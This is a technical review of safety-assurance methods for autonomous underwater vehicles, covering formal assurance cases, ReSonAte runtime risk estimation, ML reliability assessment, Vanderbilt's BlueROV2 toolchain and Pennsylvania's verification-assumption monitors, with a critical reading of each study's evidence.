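Some researchers avoid part of the problem by linking claims to evidence that a computer can recheck. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and O'Halloran, 2020) does this for a fragment of an underwater vehicle's assurance case. Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. SACM is a standard format for assurance cases that, unlike plain GSN, includes links to outside files. Foster and colleagues also added metric units to Isabelle so that requirements could include physical quantities such as speed.

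Wei and colleagues used similar proofs as part of a larger process. Their case study is an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond, where it could hit an obstacle or splash nearby workers. A component called the Last Response Engine sits between the operator and the autopilot and slows or redirects the vehicle when necessary. Engineers used a language called RoboChart to model this component as a state machine, a diagram of operating modes and the conditions for switching between them.

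One claim in the argument is that when the engine senses a nearby stationary obstacle, it switches to a cautious mode and reduces the speed to 0.1 m/s. Three of the supporting claims have evidence that a computer can check:

| Supporting claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The engine enters the cautious mode when there is a risk of collision | A query looks for the necessary transitions in the state machine |
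| It then sends a command to slow to 0.1 m/s | The state machine contains this command as the first action of the cautious mode |
| It never gets stuck with no possible next step | Isabelle checks a proof |

When Wei and colleagues deliberately introduced an error, their tool, ACME, marked the affected evidence in the diagram. An ordinary link would still have led to the old result. This is an advantage over the ALC toolchain, where engineers had to update the argument by hand after a design change.

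The tool can also check ordinary calculations. One spreadsheet lists failure rates for parts of the power supply to the vehicle's proximity sensor. At least 90% of the failure rate of safety-related parts must either do no harm by itself or be covered by a safety mechanism. In the published rows, the safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 129 units, of which 8.5 are uncovered, so the share is 93.4%. If someone removed the error correction from the microcontroller's memory, the uncovered rate would rise to 107.5 units and the share would fall to 16.7%. The tool would flag the evidence the next time it ran the check.

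Unlike the Vanderbilt team, Wei and colleagues also measured the time saved. Three engineers with similar experience each developed the vehicle's power supply unit and its assurance case using a different approach. The times below cover only the five design-time steps, because the manual approach couldn't include the runtime steps.

| Approach | Elements in the assurance case | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
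| By hand | 102 | 505 |
| General modelling tools | 98 | 185 |
| ACME | 110 | 83 |

Each argument was about as large as the pipe follower's. Most of the difference in time came from the last two steps, verification and evaluation, which took 380 minutes by hand and 4 minutes with ACME. Four minutes may be enough to run the checks, but it leaves little time to consider whether they are the right ones. Only one engineer used each approach, so the results can't separate the tool's effect from the engineer's.

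The query in one published check is described as examining transitions t4, t5 and t6, but its code retrieves t4, t6 and t7. Another rule, meant for use while the vehicle is running, accepts an obstacle reading if its values are within set limits. The default values are all zero, which the limits allow, so the rule would pass before the sensor had sent any data. Wei and colleagues tried this rule only with simulated data because the vehicle wasn't ready for operational trials.

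They also leave several claims without support, including the claim that the finished software behaves like the state machine. They stress that a proof about a model is never enough unless engineers connect the model to the real system. The proof about Vanderbilt's sonar-guided vehicle has the same weakness, since it applies to a simplified model.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to turn a written requirement into a check. An engineer writes the requirement using a fixed sentence template, and a generator turns it into a formal statement. One of three programs then checks the statement: FDR for sequences of events, PRISM for probabilities, or Isabelle for proofs. Another program adds the result to the assurance case. One of the paper's four case studies is a safety monitor for an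 underwater vehicle.

The process can run again without human help if the software model changes, but if a requirement changes, someone has to rewrite it using the template. In *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components*, Karsai (2024) pursues a similar goal for software that changes constantly, with "continuous assurance" as a regular step between integrating new code and releasing it.

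These methods work well for the Last Response Engine because engineers wrote its modes and rules explicitly. They could also work for the pipe follower's behaviour tree and failsafes, which are similar enough. They wouldn't work for the camera network, because it has no readable rule for turning toward the pipe.

The pond vehicle suggests another way to structure the pipe follower's argument. Engineers could base the collision claim on a hand-written safety controller, like the fallback in a Simplex architecture, instead of on the claim that the neural network always outputs a safe heading. The network would still have to keep the pipe in view, and the evidence for that would still come mainly from tests.

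## Could the risk estimate be updated while the vehicle was running?

Vanderbilt's software could recalculate collision risk several times a second while a vehicle was moving. However, almost all the evidence that its estimates were accurate comes from a simulated car. For the BlueROV2, the team published the estimate from one simulated run, with no count of actual collisions to compare it with.

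*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of the same name, short for Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems. The method estimates the current risk from the vehicle's faults, its surroundings and the output of its monitors, so the safety argument can account for changes during the mission, such as a blocked camera.

### From a rock to a collision

The calculation starts with a bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw from a hazard analysis. The left side shows threats, the events that can cause the vehicle to lose control of a hazard. That loss of control is the top event, shown in the middle. Paths run from each threat through preventive barriers to the top event, then through recovery barriers to the consequences on the right.

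Here is an invented example for a pipe follower that might hit a rock:

| Part of the diagram | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A rock appears in the vehicle's path | 0.02 a minute |
| Preventive barrier | The steering network turns away in time | Fails with chance 0.1 |
| Top event | The vehicle is dangerously close to the rock | 0.002 a minute |
| Recovery barrier | A safety controller stops the vehicle | Fails with chance 0.2 |
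| Consequence | The vehicle hits the rock | 0.0004 a minute |

A rock appears about once every 50 minutes, and each barrier lets through only the share of cases it fails to stop. The collision rate *r* is therefore 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0004 a minute. The chance of at least one collision in *t* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

which is about 1.2% for a 30-minute mission.

Suppose the assurance monitor then raises an alarm in a cloud of silt, and the steering network failed half the time in such conditions in earlier simulations. The network's chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises *r* to 0.002 a minute and the 30-minute risk to 5.8%. If the silt cleared after five minutes, the risk for the whole mission would be about 2%.

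When a diagram has several threats, ReSonAte adds up the rates at which they lead to the top event. Engineers can set a maximum acceptable rate for each consequence. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the matching goal in the safety argument no longer holds, and the vehicle can stop or surface. Hartsell's dissertation, *Safety Assurance Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, lists this periodic re-evaluation of the argument as a contribution. In the 2021 experiments, though, the software only calculated the risk. Hartsell and colleagues left for future work the use of the estimate to switch controllers or start contingency plans.

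### Filling in the tables

To measure how well a barrier works, the team simulates scenes with only one kind of threat and counts how often the top event follows. If it follows in *k* of *n* scenes with a particular fault, the failure chance for that fault is

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession. It avoids assigning a failure probability of zero to a barrier just because it never failed in a few tests. The steering network failed in one of 18 scenes, so the formula gives it a failure probability of 0.1.

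Testing every combination of faults would take too many runs, so the team measures the effect of each fault separately and multiplies the results. Suppose a barrier works 40% of the time overall, 20% of the time with a blurred left camera and 30% with a blurred right one. With both cameras blurred, the estimated success rate is 0.4 × (0.2 ÷ 0.4) × (0.3 ÷ 0.4), or 15%. If the vehicle can compensate for one blurred camera by using the other, the real rate could be much lower.

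An assurance monitor's output can take any value, so the team fits a smooth curve relating it to the chance of failure instead of filling in a table. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the curve for a car. The chance of failure is 43% when the monitor's output is 0, 67% at 20 (the team's threshold for an unfamiliar input), and 99% at 100.

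The curve is more useful than a plain alarm because the team fits it to barrier failures in simulation. If a monitor's output were unrelated to those failures, the curve would be nearly flat and the output would barely change the risk estimate.

### 608 simulated drives

The main experiment used a car in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network drives using three cameras, and a separate system uses radar for emergency braking. The bow-tie diagram has two threats, pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. For both, the network is the preventive barrier and emergency braking is the recovery barrier. The team ran 300 scenarios to measure how well the network handled vehicles, then used the same values for pedestrians because the network seemed to handle both about equally well.

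Rain made the simulated radar noisier. Emergency braking worked about 83% of the time in the lightest rain but only 4% to 6% of the time in rain above 60 on the simulator's 100-point scale. The two lowest values, 4.2% and 5.6%, are what Laplace's rule gives for 22 failures in 22 scenes and 16 failures in 16, so braking may have failed in every heavy-rain scene.

To check the risk estimates, the team ran the car through 46 scenes with different weather, adding glare and blurring or partly covering the cameras. The car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute over 608 runs. The table compares estimated and observed collisions per minute for six of the scenes, from mild to severe conditions, averaged over 20 runs each.

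| Scene | Estimated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates follow the observed rates well, and with 20 runs per scene, chance alone could explain differences of this size.

Hartsell and colleagues also compared ReSonAte's changing estimate with a constant rate of 0.829, using all 608 runs. They report a likelihood ratio of 30.9 in ReSonAte's favour, but this figure is the ratio's natural logarithm. The observed collisions were therefore about 26 trillion times as likely under ReSonAte's estimates as under the constant rate. The constant rate had an advantage because the team calculated it from the same runs.

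That factor is large because it combines many runs, and the average gain per run is only about 5%. A constant estimate is easy to improve on when the weather varies this much. A simple rule based on rainfall might have done nearly as well, but the team didn't test one.

The estimates were too high in the most dangerous conditions, as Hartsell and colleagues point out. They don't mention that the estimates also tended to be too low in the safest ones. For estimates of up to one collision a minute, their best-fitting line is

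observed rate = 0.159 + 0.848 × estimated rate

so an estimate of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.33 actual collisions a minute. This error matters more for a safety argument because it makes the vehicle look safer than it is.

The test was also not fully independent, because the town and route never changed and a few of the 46 scenes had already supplied data for the tables.

The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time for each control cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds and GPU memory use from 47% to 87%. Hartsell and colleagues write that real-time systems often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds, which this set-up would miss even on a desktop computer with four graphics cards. An underwater vehicle would need monitors that require less computation, such as the one-class network that Cai and Koutsoukos ran in about 2 milliseconds.

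### One underwater run

The simulated BlueROV2 had to follow a pipeline while avoiding stationary obstacles. An obstacle within 30 metres counted as a threat, and one within 5 metres as the top event. The team filled in the tables from 350 simulations, varying the obstacle's size (0.5 to 10 metres), the distance at which it appeared (5 to 30 metres), and the efficiency of thruster 1 (0 to 60%).

In the published run, thruster 1 dropped to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25. The estimate fell to 0.15 after the controller rebalanced the thrusters. An engineer would expect both changes, but they don't show that either estimate was accurate. Hartsell and colleagues write that they were still validating the estimates over large numbers of simulations.

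They also don't give the period these two probabilities cover, which was one minute for the car. If it is also one minute here, a vehicle whose estimate stayed at 0.15 for 30 minutes would have a 99% chance of a collision. The estimate may apply only to a short period near an obstacle, but an operator would need to know that before deciding whether to end the mission.

The simulations varied the efficiency of only thruster 1. In the separate thruster study, faults in the rear thrusters disrupted the vehicle far more than faults in the front ones, so values measured for thruster 1 may be wrong for the others.

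Sigdel's *Tools for Assured Autonomy* describes a student project that could have helped with the missing validation. The project added a plugin to the ALC toolchain that extracts collisions and top events from recorded BlueROV2 simulations and passes them to ReSonAte. The slides cover the workflow but include no collision rates. Vanderbilt University's project page cites the car and underwater simulations as the method's demonstrations.

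### When barriers fail together

ReSonAte multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently. In the rock example, suppose the steering network and the safety controller use the same sonar, and the controller fails every time the network does. The collision rate is then 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002 a minute, five times the estimate. The 30-minute risk is 5.8% instead of the estimated 1.2%, even though no monitor has raised an alarm.

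Engineers can reduce this problem by including common causes in the tables. If silt weakens both barriers, for example, they can measure each barrier's chance of failure in silt and in clear water, and multiply only values measured in the same conditions.

The published formula for uncertain conditions loses this connection because it averages the failure chances for each side of the diagram separately and then multiplies the averages. Suppose silt and clear water are equally likely, and each barrier has a 0.5 chance of failing in silt and a 0.1 chance in clear water. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the chance that both fail. The correct answer is the average of 0.25 in silt and 0.01 in clear water, which is 0.13.

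The problem disappears when the software is given the conditions around the vehicle, and Hartsell and colleagues assume that it is. An underwater vehicle would have to estimate silt and currents from its own sensors.

The estimates also come without a margin of error. One failure in 18 scenes is consistent with a true failure chance as high as 27%, at 95% confidence. Using 27% in the rock example would raise the 30-minute risk from 1.2% to 3.2%. Hartsell and colleagues plan to add confidence bounds that reflect uncertainty about the vehicle's condition and surroundings, but having few test scenes would add further uncertainty.

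The threat rates are another source of error because the team measured them in its own simulator. If rocks are twice as common at a real site, the true collision rate is twice the estimate, even if the barrier tables are accurate.

A hazard missing from the diagram adds nothing to the estimate. The underwater experiment covered only collisions with stationary obstacles, so a vehicle could drift into a fishing net while its estimated risk stayed low. A monitor might detect something unusual, but ReSonAte would use the monitor's output only to adjust the estimated risk of hitting an obstacle.

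Bow-tie diagrams are also poor at representing accidents in which every part works as intended. Two vehicles might each turn correctly to avoid a rock and hit each other. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams describe simple chains of events and can't represent complex interactions, but consider such chains sufficient for many common hazards. A thesis on autonomous marine systems, *Methods and models for analyzing and controlling the safety in operations*, stresses the need to consider unsafe interactions when identifying hazards. Drawing a separate bow-tie for each vehicle would make these interactions easy to miss.

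### Searching for dangerous scenes

The simulated car crashed often enough for the team to estimate failure chances from a few hundred random scenes. That would be too few for a reliable vehicle. If a barrier fails once in 10,000 encounters, 300 scenes will probably contain no failures. Laplace's rule would then give a failure chance of 1 in 302, about 33 times too high.

Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore developed two ways to search for dangerous scenes, again using a car in CARLA. Random neighbourhood search tries random scenes until it finds a risky one, then tries similar scenes before moving on. Guided Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to earlier results and chooses scenes where the predicted risk is high or very uncertain. Both searches limit how much conditions can change between consecutive scenes, with rain, for example, changing by at most 5 points.

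The team compared these with three standard methods, running 250 scenes with each. Grid search works through combinations in order, and Halton sampling spreads the scenes evenly. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Method | High-risk scenes | Total time (minutes) | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 | 27.2 |
| Random | 66% | 323 | 30.7 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 | 33.8 |
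| Random neighbourhood | 83% | 332 | 37.5 |
| Guided Bayesian | 92% | 897 | 15.4 |

The guided Bayesian search found the highest share of high-risk scenes, but it was so slow that it found the fewest per hour. Random neighbourhood search is the better choice if computing time is limited, although it found only about a tenth more per hour than Halton sampling.

These results depend on how the team defined risk. Each scene's score was ReSonAte's average estimated collision rate plus a penalty for running stop signs or red lights and for leaving the route, but not for collisions. If the car crashed in a scene that ReSonAte rated as safe, the crash itself would not have raised the score. The search finds scenes that ReSonAte already rates as dangerous, but engineers checking its tables most need the scenes whose risk it underestimates.

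A scene counted as high-risk if it scored above 0.65, a value that only 5% of the calibration scenes exceeded. Ramakrishna and colleagues justify this threshold by assuming that the new scenes came from the same distribution as the calibration scenes. If so, random sampling should have found about 5% high-risk scenes, but it found 66%. The calibration scenes were evidently much milder, so ReSonAte's tables may have been unreliable for many of the new scenes.

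The team used 50 of the dangerous scenes to retrain the driving network, though it could have used them to improve the tables instead. On 80 test scenes, the number with a collision, a traffic violation or a route deviation fell from 11 to 6. This is promising, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The test set also included scenes where the system had previously failed, which gave the retrained network an advantage.

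If engineers add dangerous scenes to ReSonAte's tables because barriers are likely to fail in them, the barriers will look less reliable than they are in normal use. To correct for this, the engineers would have to weight each scene by how often the vehicle is likely to meet such conditions.

### Starting from the conditions of use

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues base their method on those weights. They start with an operational profile, a probability distribution describing how often a component will receive each kind of input in use, and then calculate the chance that a classifier will mislabel the next input.

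Suppose a network recognises pipes under three conditions:

| Water | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Dim | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Silty | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |

The overall error rate is 1.32%, and most errors occur in silt. If the network were used at a site where 20% of the images were silty and 55% were clear, its error rate would rise to about 4.3%. An accuracy figure can therefore be misleading when the test set has a different mix of conditions from the site.

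Zhao and colleagues divide the possible inputs into much smaller groups:

1. They choose regions so small that every image in one should have the same label.
2. They use collected data to estimate how likely each region is to occur in use.
3. They sample slightly altered images from each region and measure how often the network mislabels them.
4. They multiply each region's error rate by its probability and add the results. With too many regions to test, they take a random sample and calculate a confidence limit.

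The team applied the method to another simulated BlueROV2, with eight thrusters and a stereo camera. It followed waypoints through a model of a wave tank and had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. Each image contained 196,608 numbers, too many to divide directly into regions, so the team first used a variational autoencoder to compress it to eight numbers.

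The method depends on the strong assumption that the collected images represent future use, although Zhao and colleagues note that developers often balance training data between categories instead. It also uses the network's own majority vote to label any region that contains no labelled image. If the network consistently mistakes silt-covered pipes for seabed, its errors in such regions will count as correct answers.

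Zhao and colleagues' estimate doesn't change during the mission. It has a stated confidence limit, which ReSonAte's doesn't, but it covers only whether the network names an object correctly, not whether it locates the object accurately, detects it in time or keeps track of it. They use a separate fault tree to trace how a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to equipment it is inspecting. They suggest basing the acceptable risk on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but note a lack of data on that performance.

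The two methods could be combined. Zhao and colleagues count only the first image in which an object appears, so that successive images of the same object don't count as separate evidence. This gives a probability of error per encounter, which is the kind of number used for a bow-tie barrier. Engineers could calculate it separately for clear and silty water and enter the upper confidence limits in ReSonAte's tables, which would make the risk estimate more cautious where test data are scarce.

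Such a combination would still depend on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones. Zhao and colleagues planned to test their method in a real wave tank, with artificial waves and changing light.

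## Did the tools and results hold up outside Vanderbilt's own simulations?

Only some parts of the work were tested outside Vanderbilt's own simulations, and the team's papers, project pages and videos don't describe a BlueROV2 running the software in water. The closest thing to an outside test of the pipeline problem came from University of Pennsylvania researchers, who linked a proof about a pipe-following vehicle to monitors that check whether the proof still applies, but they too worked in a simulator.

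### No reported run in water

The 2021 thruster study, *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, left the move to a real BlueROV2 to future research. A later project page, Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy*, describes the software as "prepared to operate on the real ROV hardware" but mentions no trial in a tank or at sea. The videos Vanderbilt lists, the latest from October 2021, show the vehicle tracking pipes, coping with thruster faults and searching for a lost flight recorder, all in simulation. The team may have put a vehicle in water without publishing the result.

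The plan for the real vehicle was to have a small onboard computer, either a Raspberry Pi or an Nvidia Jetson, run the autonomy software and send commands to a Pixhawk, the BlueROV2's standard low-level controller. This setup covers the commands to the thrusters, but the incoming information would be harder to replace because the simulator supplies it in a convenient form.

The simulated controller steers by waypoints, so it needs the vehicle's position. Because satellite navigation doesn't work under water, a real vehicle would have to estimate that position from other sensors. The fault network also needs a speed reading from each of the six thrusters every second, so one broken speed sensor could look like a broken thruster.

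The sonar is probably the largest gap. Vanderbilt built its simulated side-scan sonar from Gazebo's laser sensor and used the same simulation to produce labelled images for training the network that finds the pipe. A laser model doesn't by itself reproduce effects such as echoes that bounce more than once. A network trained on these simulated images, or a monitor calibrated on them, might do badly on real ones.

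### Tests on small cars

The project ran some of its ideas on physical machines. DeepNNCar, the remote-control car from the assurance-case study, drove indoors under a mixture of commands from a neural network and a safety supervisor. Vanderbilt University reports that the car left its track 60% less often than with the network alone, at about 0.4 m/s. This is useful evidence for mixing the commands, but it may not apply to an underwater vehicle, which may drift in situations where a car on an indoor track could stop.

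The result from the small racing car is more relevant because its reachability analysis ran on a Jetson TX2, one of the computers planned for the BlueROV2. Karsai and colleagues measured 20 runs with each of two learned controllers and found that the analysis added about 7 to 20 milliseconds on average. An underwater vehicle whose behaviour tree runs once a second could spare that time, although the sonar networks and their monitors would also need the computer.

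The team also ran a depth-estimation network in real time on a physical Jetson Nano, a smaller computer, using camera images of obstacles in simulated murky water.

### The public release

On 16 March 2023, Vanderbilt University (2023) announced a public release of the toolchain with the BlueROV2 software as a worked example. In headless mode, users choose a ready-made scenario and set options such as the mission file and fault detection. The toolchain then runs the simulation and plots the results. Users can also start the example by hand in a browser-based code editor.

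The second way shows what the vehicle is doing but takes more work. Vanderbilt University's *Behaviour Tree complex example with BlueROV2 UUV* (2021) has the user open five terminal windows:

1. The first starts a container with the core ROS programs.
2. The second starts another container with the simulated vehicle.
3. The third opens a viewer that colours each node of the behaviour tree blue for running, green for success or red for failure.
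4. The fourth opens a program that plots live data, such as the output of an assurance monitor.
5. The fifth opens a view of the vehicle on its mission.

The software was already outdated when it was released. The BlueROV2 package uses ROS Kinetic, and the thruster study specifies Ubuntu 16.04 as the real vehicle's operating system. Standard support for both ended in April 2021, almost two years before the release.

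This is mostly an inconvenience for someone repeating the simulations, because containers preserve the old programs. It matters more on a vehicle, where engineers would have to keep an unsupported system on the onboard computer or move the software to a newer version of ROS. If they moved it, they would need to repeat the tests, because the evidence in the assurance case would describe the old software.

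There was also a hosted version that spared users the installation. *ALC Toolchain*, its page on a research portal, requires an account.

### Students and outside users

DARPA wanted the program's tools "made widely available for use in commercial and defense sectors", according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the program's software site. The portal lists the ALC Design Studio, NNV and ReSonAte, but a listing isn't evidence that anyone outside the teams that built them used them.

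The little evidence from users comes mainly from students close to the project. Karsai mentored McClellan, who connected Scenic to the toolchain. Sigdel, who wrote the ReSonAte plugin, had Karsai as principal investigator and Hartsell as one of two mentors. Their projects suggest that a newcomer can extend the toolchain when its developers are nearby to answer questions. They can't show whether an engineer at another company could install it, model a different vehicle and get results without help. Usability for skilled engineers was one of the project's measures of success, and judging it would take a trial with them.

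Karsai later gave a talk on the tools with the subtitle "An Experience Report". Its published abstract describes the goal of an engineering process for systematic assurance but gives no findings about users or physical underwater vehicles.

Individual parts of the toolchain have had tougher tests. NNV's fifth place in the 2026 competition is good independent evidence that it works on standalone networks, but the autoencoder monitor did badly on Kaur and colleagues' simulated drives. Neither test covered the whole toolchain.

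### A proof with its conditions attached

The Pennsylvania team worked on the program's pipeline-inspection problem. A proof about a vehicle holds only under certain conditions, such as a starting position within some range, and nobody can be sure at sea that those conditions still hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose treating each condition as a separate assumption, building a monitor for each, and combining the monitors' outputs into one estimate of the chance that the proof applies.

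Their vehicle inspects a pipe with a sideways-facing sonar. It counts as safe at a given moment if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. Below 10 metres the vehicle is too close, and beyond 50 the pipe is out of sonar range. Vanderbilt's obstacle proof covered only the risk of coming too close.

A neural network steers the vehicle. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, and it issues a command every two seconds based on two readings:

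measured range = distance to pipe ÷ cos(heading)

measured heading = heading + *d* × commanded turn

The heading is the angle between the vehicle's direction and the pipe's. For example, at 20 metres from the pipe and a heading of 25 degrees, the sonar measures 22.1 metres because it measures along a slanted line. The number *d* represents the delay in the heading sensor during turns, and the proof allows any value from −0.1 to 1.5. If *d* is 1, a commanded turn of 10 degrees makes the reading wrong by 10 degrees.

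To find out where the vehicle is safe, the researchers divided the possible starting states and model settings into small boxes and ran reachability analysis on each. The boxes that passed make up the verified region. The proof then depends on two assumptions:

- the vehicle's distance and heading are inside the verified region
- the vehicle and its sensors behave as the model predicts

### Two monitors and one number

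The position monitor is a particle filter. It keeps many guesses about the vehicle's distance and heading, moves each one as the model predicts, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest readings. Its output is the share of the total weight held by guesses inside the verified region. If 800 of 1,000 equally weighted guesses are inside, the output is 0.8.

The model monitor uses a program called ModelGuard to test whether any permitted version of the model could have produced the last four readings. If so, it outputs 1. Otherwise, according to the paper, it outputs the share of model settings it has ruled out. That looks like a mistake in the description, because ruling out more settings should lower confidence in the model.

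Raw outputs like these are often poorly calibrated. A calibrated monitor that outputs 0.8 on many occasions is right on about 80% of them. Ruchkin and colleagues correct each output *m* using Platt scaling:

corrected output = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*cL* + *k*)), where *L* = ln(*m* ÷ (1 − *m*))

They choose *c* and *k* to fit recorded data. For example, *c* = −0.5 and *k* = 0 turn an overconfident 0.9 into 0.75. They can also penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence when fitting the two numbers.

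The last step is to combine the monitors' outputs. Because the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest method is to multiply the outputs, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The team also tried squaring this product to be more cautious, and taking a weighted average. An average is a strange choice here, because if one monitor outputs 1 and the other 0, an equally weighted average gives 0.5 even though the proof doesn't apply. Two other methods, logistic regression and a Bayesian update, learn the combination from recordings of both monitors' outputs.

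Suppose a fin sticks while the vehicle is well inside the verified region. The position monitor stays at 0.95 at first, but the vehicle turns more slowly than the model predicts, so the model monitor falls to 0.2. Their product is 0.19, and an engineer can tell from the two values which assumption caused the drop.

Vanderbilt's image monitors might not react to the fin, because the images could still look normal. When the monitors do raise an alarm, someone has to work out whether it affects any proof. The Pennsylvania monitors avoid this step because each one checks a condition that the proof uses.

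### 194 simulated approaches

The team tested the method in a simulator more detailed than the model used in the proof. The vehicle started 12 to 22 metres from the pipe, heading towards it at 5 to 25 degrees, and had to turn sharply left before it came within 10 metres. Some starting states were outside the verified region. In about a third of the runs, a fin stuck, which limited how fast the vehicle could turn.

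Ruchkin and colleagues collected 194 runs and evaluated 3,880 predictions, all from the first 20 seconds of a run. They tuned the monitors on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives the average results for predicting safety. The average calibration error is the typical difference between a monitor's confidence and the observed rate of safety. The largest overestimate comes from the worst of ten confidence bands, and a negative number means the monitor was too cautious in every band. AUROC is the ranking score used in the earlier monitor tests, where guessing scores 50%.

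| Method | Average calibration error | Largest overestimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position monitor alone | 0.111 | 0.316 | 79.6% |
| Model monitor alone | 0.239 | 0.317 | 65.9% |
| Product | 0.107 | 0.184 | 82.1% |
| Squared product | 0.239 | −0.044 | 82.1% |
| Weighted average | 0.188 | 0.417 | 80.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.143 | 82.9% |
| Bayesian update | 0.140 | 0.220 | 91.7% |

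All five combinations were better than either monitor alone at separating safe moments from unsafe ones, though mostly by a few points. For the underwater vehicle, only the product and logistic regression had a lower average calibration error than the position monitor, although Ruchkin and colleagues write in their abstract that the combined monitors are calibrated better than the individual ones. The product's advantage was 0.004, far smaller than the variation between repeats. The abstract's claim fits their other example, a simulated car climbing a hill, better. There, four of the five combinations were better calibrated than both single monitors.

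A more encouraging result is that the underwater vehicle was safe only 6% of the time when at least one assumption failed. If it had usually been safe anyway, low confidence would mostly have produced false alarms.

An overestimate of 0.184 is worrying in a safety monitor. In a band where the product averaged 0.8, it would mean the vehicle was safe only about 62% of the time. Penalising overconfidence more heavily changed the product's largest overestimate to −0.080, meaning it no longer overestimated safety, but nearly tripled its average error to 0.31. Squaring the product without the extra penalty also removed the overestimate and gave a smaller average error of 0.24. For the hill-climbing car, the same penalty barely helped the product because the model monitor became more overconfident at the top of its scale, so an engineer would have to check the effect on each new vehicle.

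### How much the theory guarantees

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove limits on the calibration error, which would be valuable if they were tight. Their limit for the product depends on the largest calibration error of each monitor, which in the underwater tests averaged 0.41 for the position monitor and 0.317 for the model monitor. Putting these into the formula gives a limit of at least

0.41 + 0.317 + 0.41 × 0.317 = 0.86

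on a scale that ends at 1. The measured error in predicting the two assumptions was 0.109. The method therefore worked much better than the theorem promises, and the evidence for this vehicle comes from the 194 runs. Even that sample is smaller than 3,880 predictions suggests, since the 20 predictions from one run concern nearly the same event.

The theory also treats the two assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues consider this cautious unless both can fail from the same cause. But for a simple product, the estimate is still cautious when the cause is shared. If each assumption holds 90% of the time and they always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, while the product gives 81%. Their warning does apply to a system that needs only one of the two assumptions to hold, such as one that needs only one of its two sensors to work. Treating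 the assumptions as independent would then give 99% when the true figure is 90%. ReSonAte's barrier calculation has the same problem of overestimating safety when failures share a cause.

### What the Pennsylvania study left untested

The study is independent of Vanderbilt's results, but both teams worked in the same DARPA program and used simulations based on UUV Simulator. Northrop Grumman helped develop the Pennsylvania version. If the simulator misrepresents how a vehicle turns in a current, both teams' results could contain the same error.

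The controller also received the range and heading as numbers, so the proof doesn't cover a network that has to find the pipe in a camera or sonar image. The team only measured predictions and didn't have the vehicle switch to a safer controller when confidence fell, so it's unknown how often a warning would have come early enough to save the inspection. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning instead of a final judgment on safety.

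Some sensor errors could get past both monitors. If the sonar always overstated distance by five metres, its readings would still change much as the model predicts when the vehicle moves, so the model monitor would probably not flag them. The position monitor would place the vehicle about five metres too far from the pipe. A vehicle that appeared to be 14 metres away, well within the safe range, could already be at 9 metres. Detecting the error would require a second distance measurement that doesn't depend on the same sonar.
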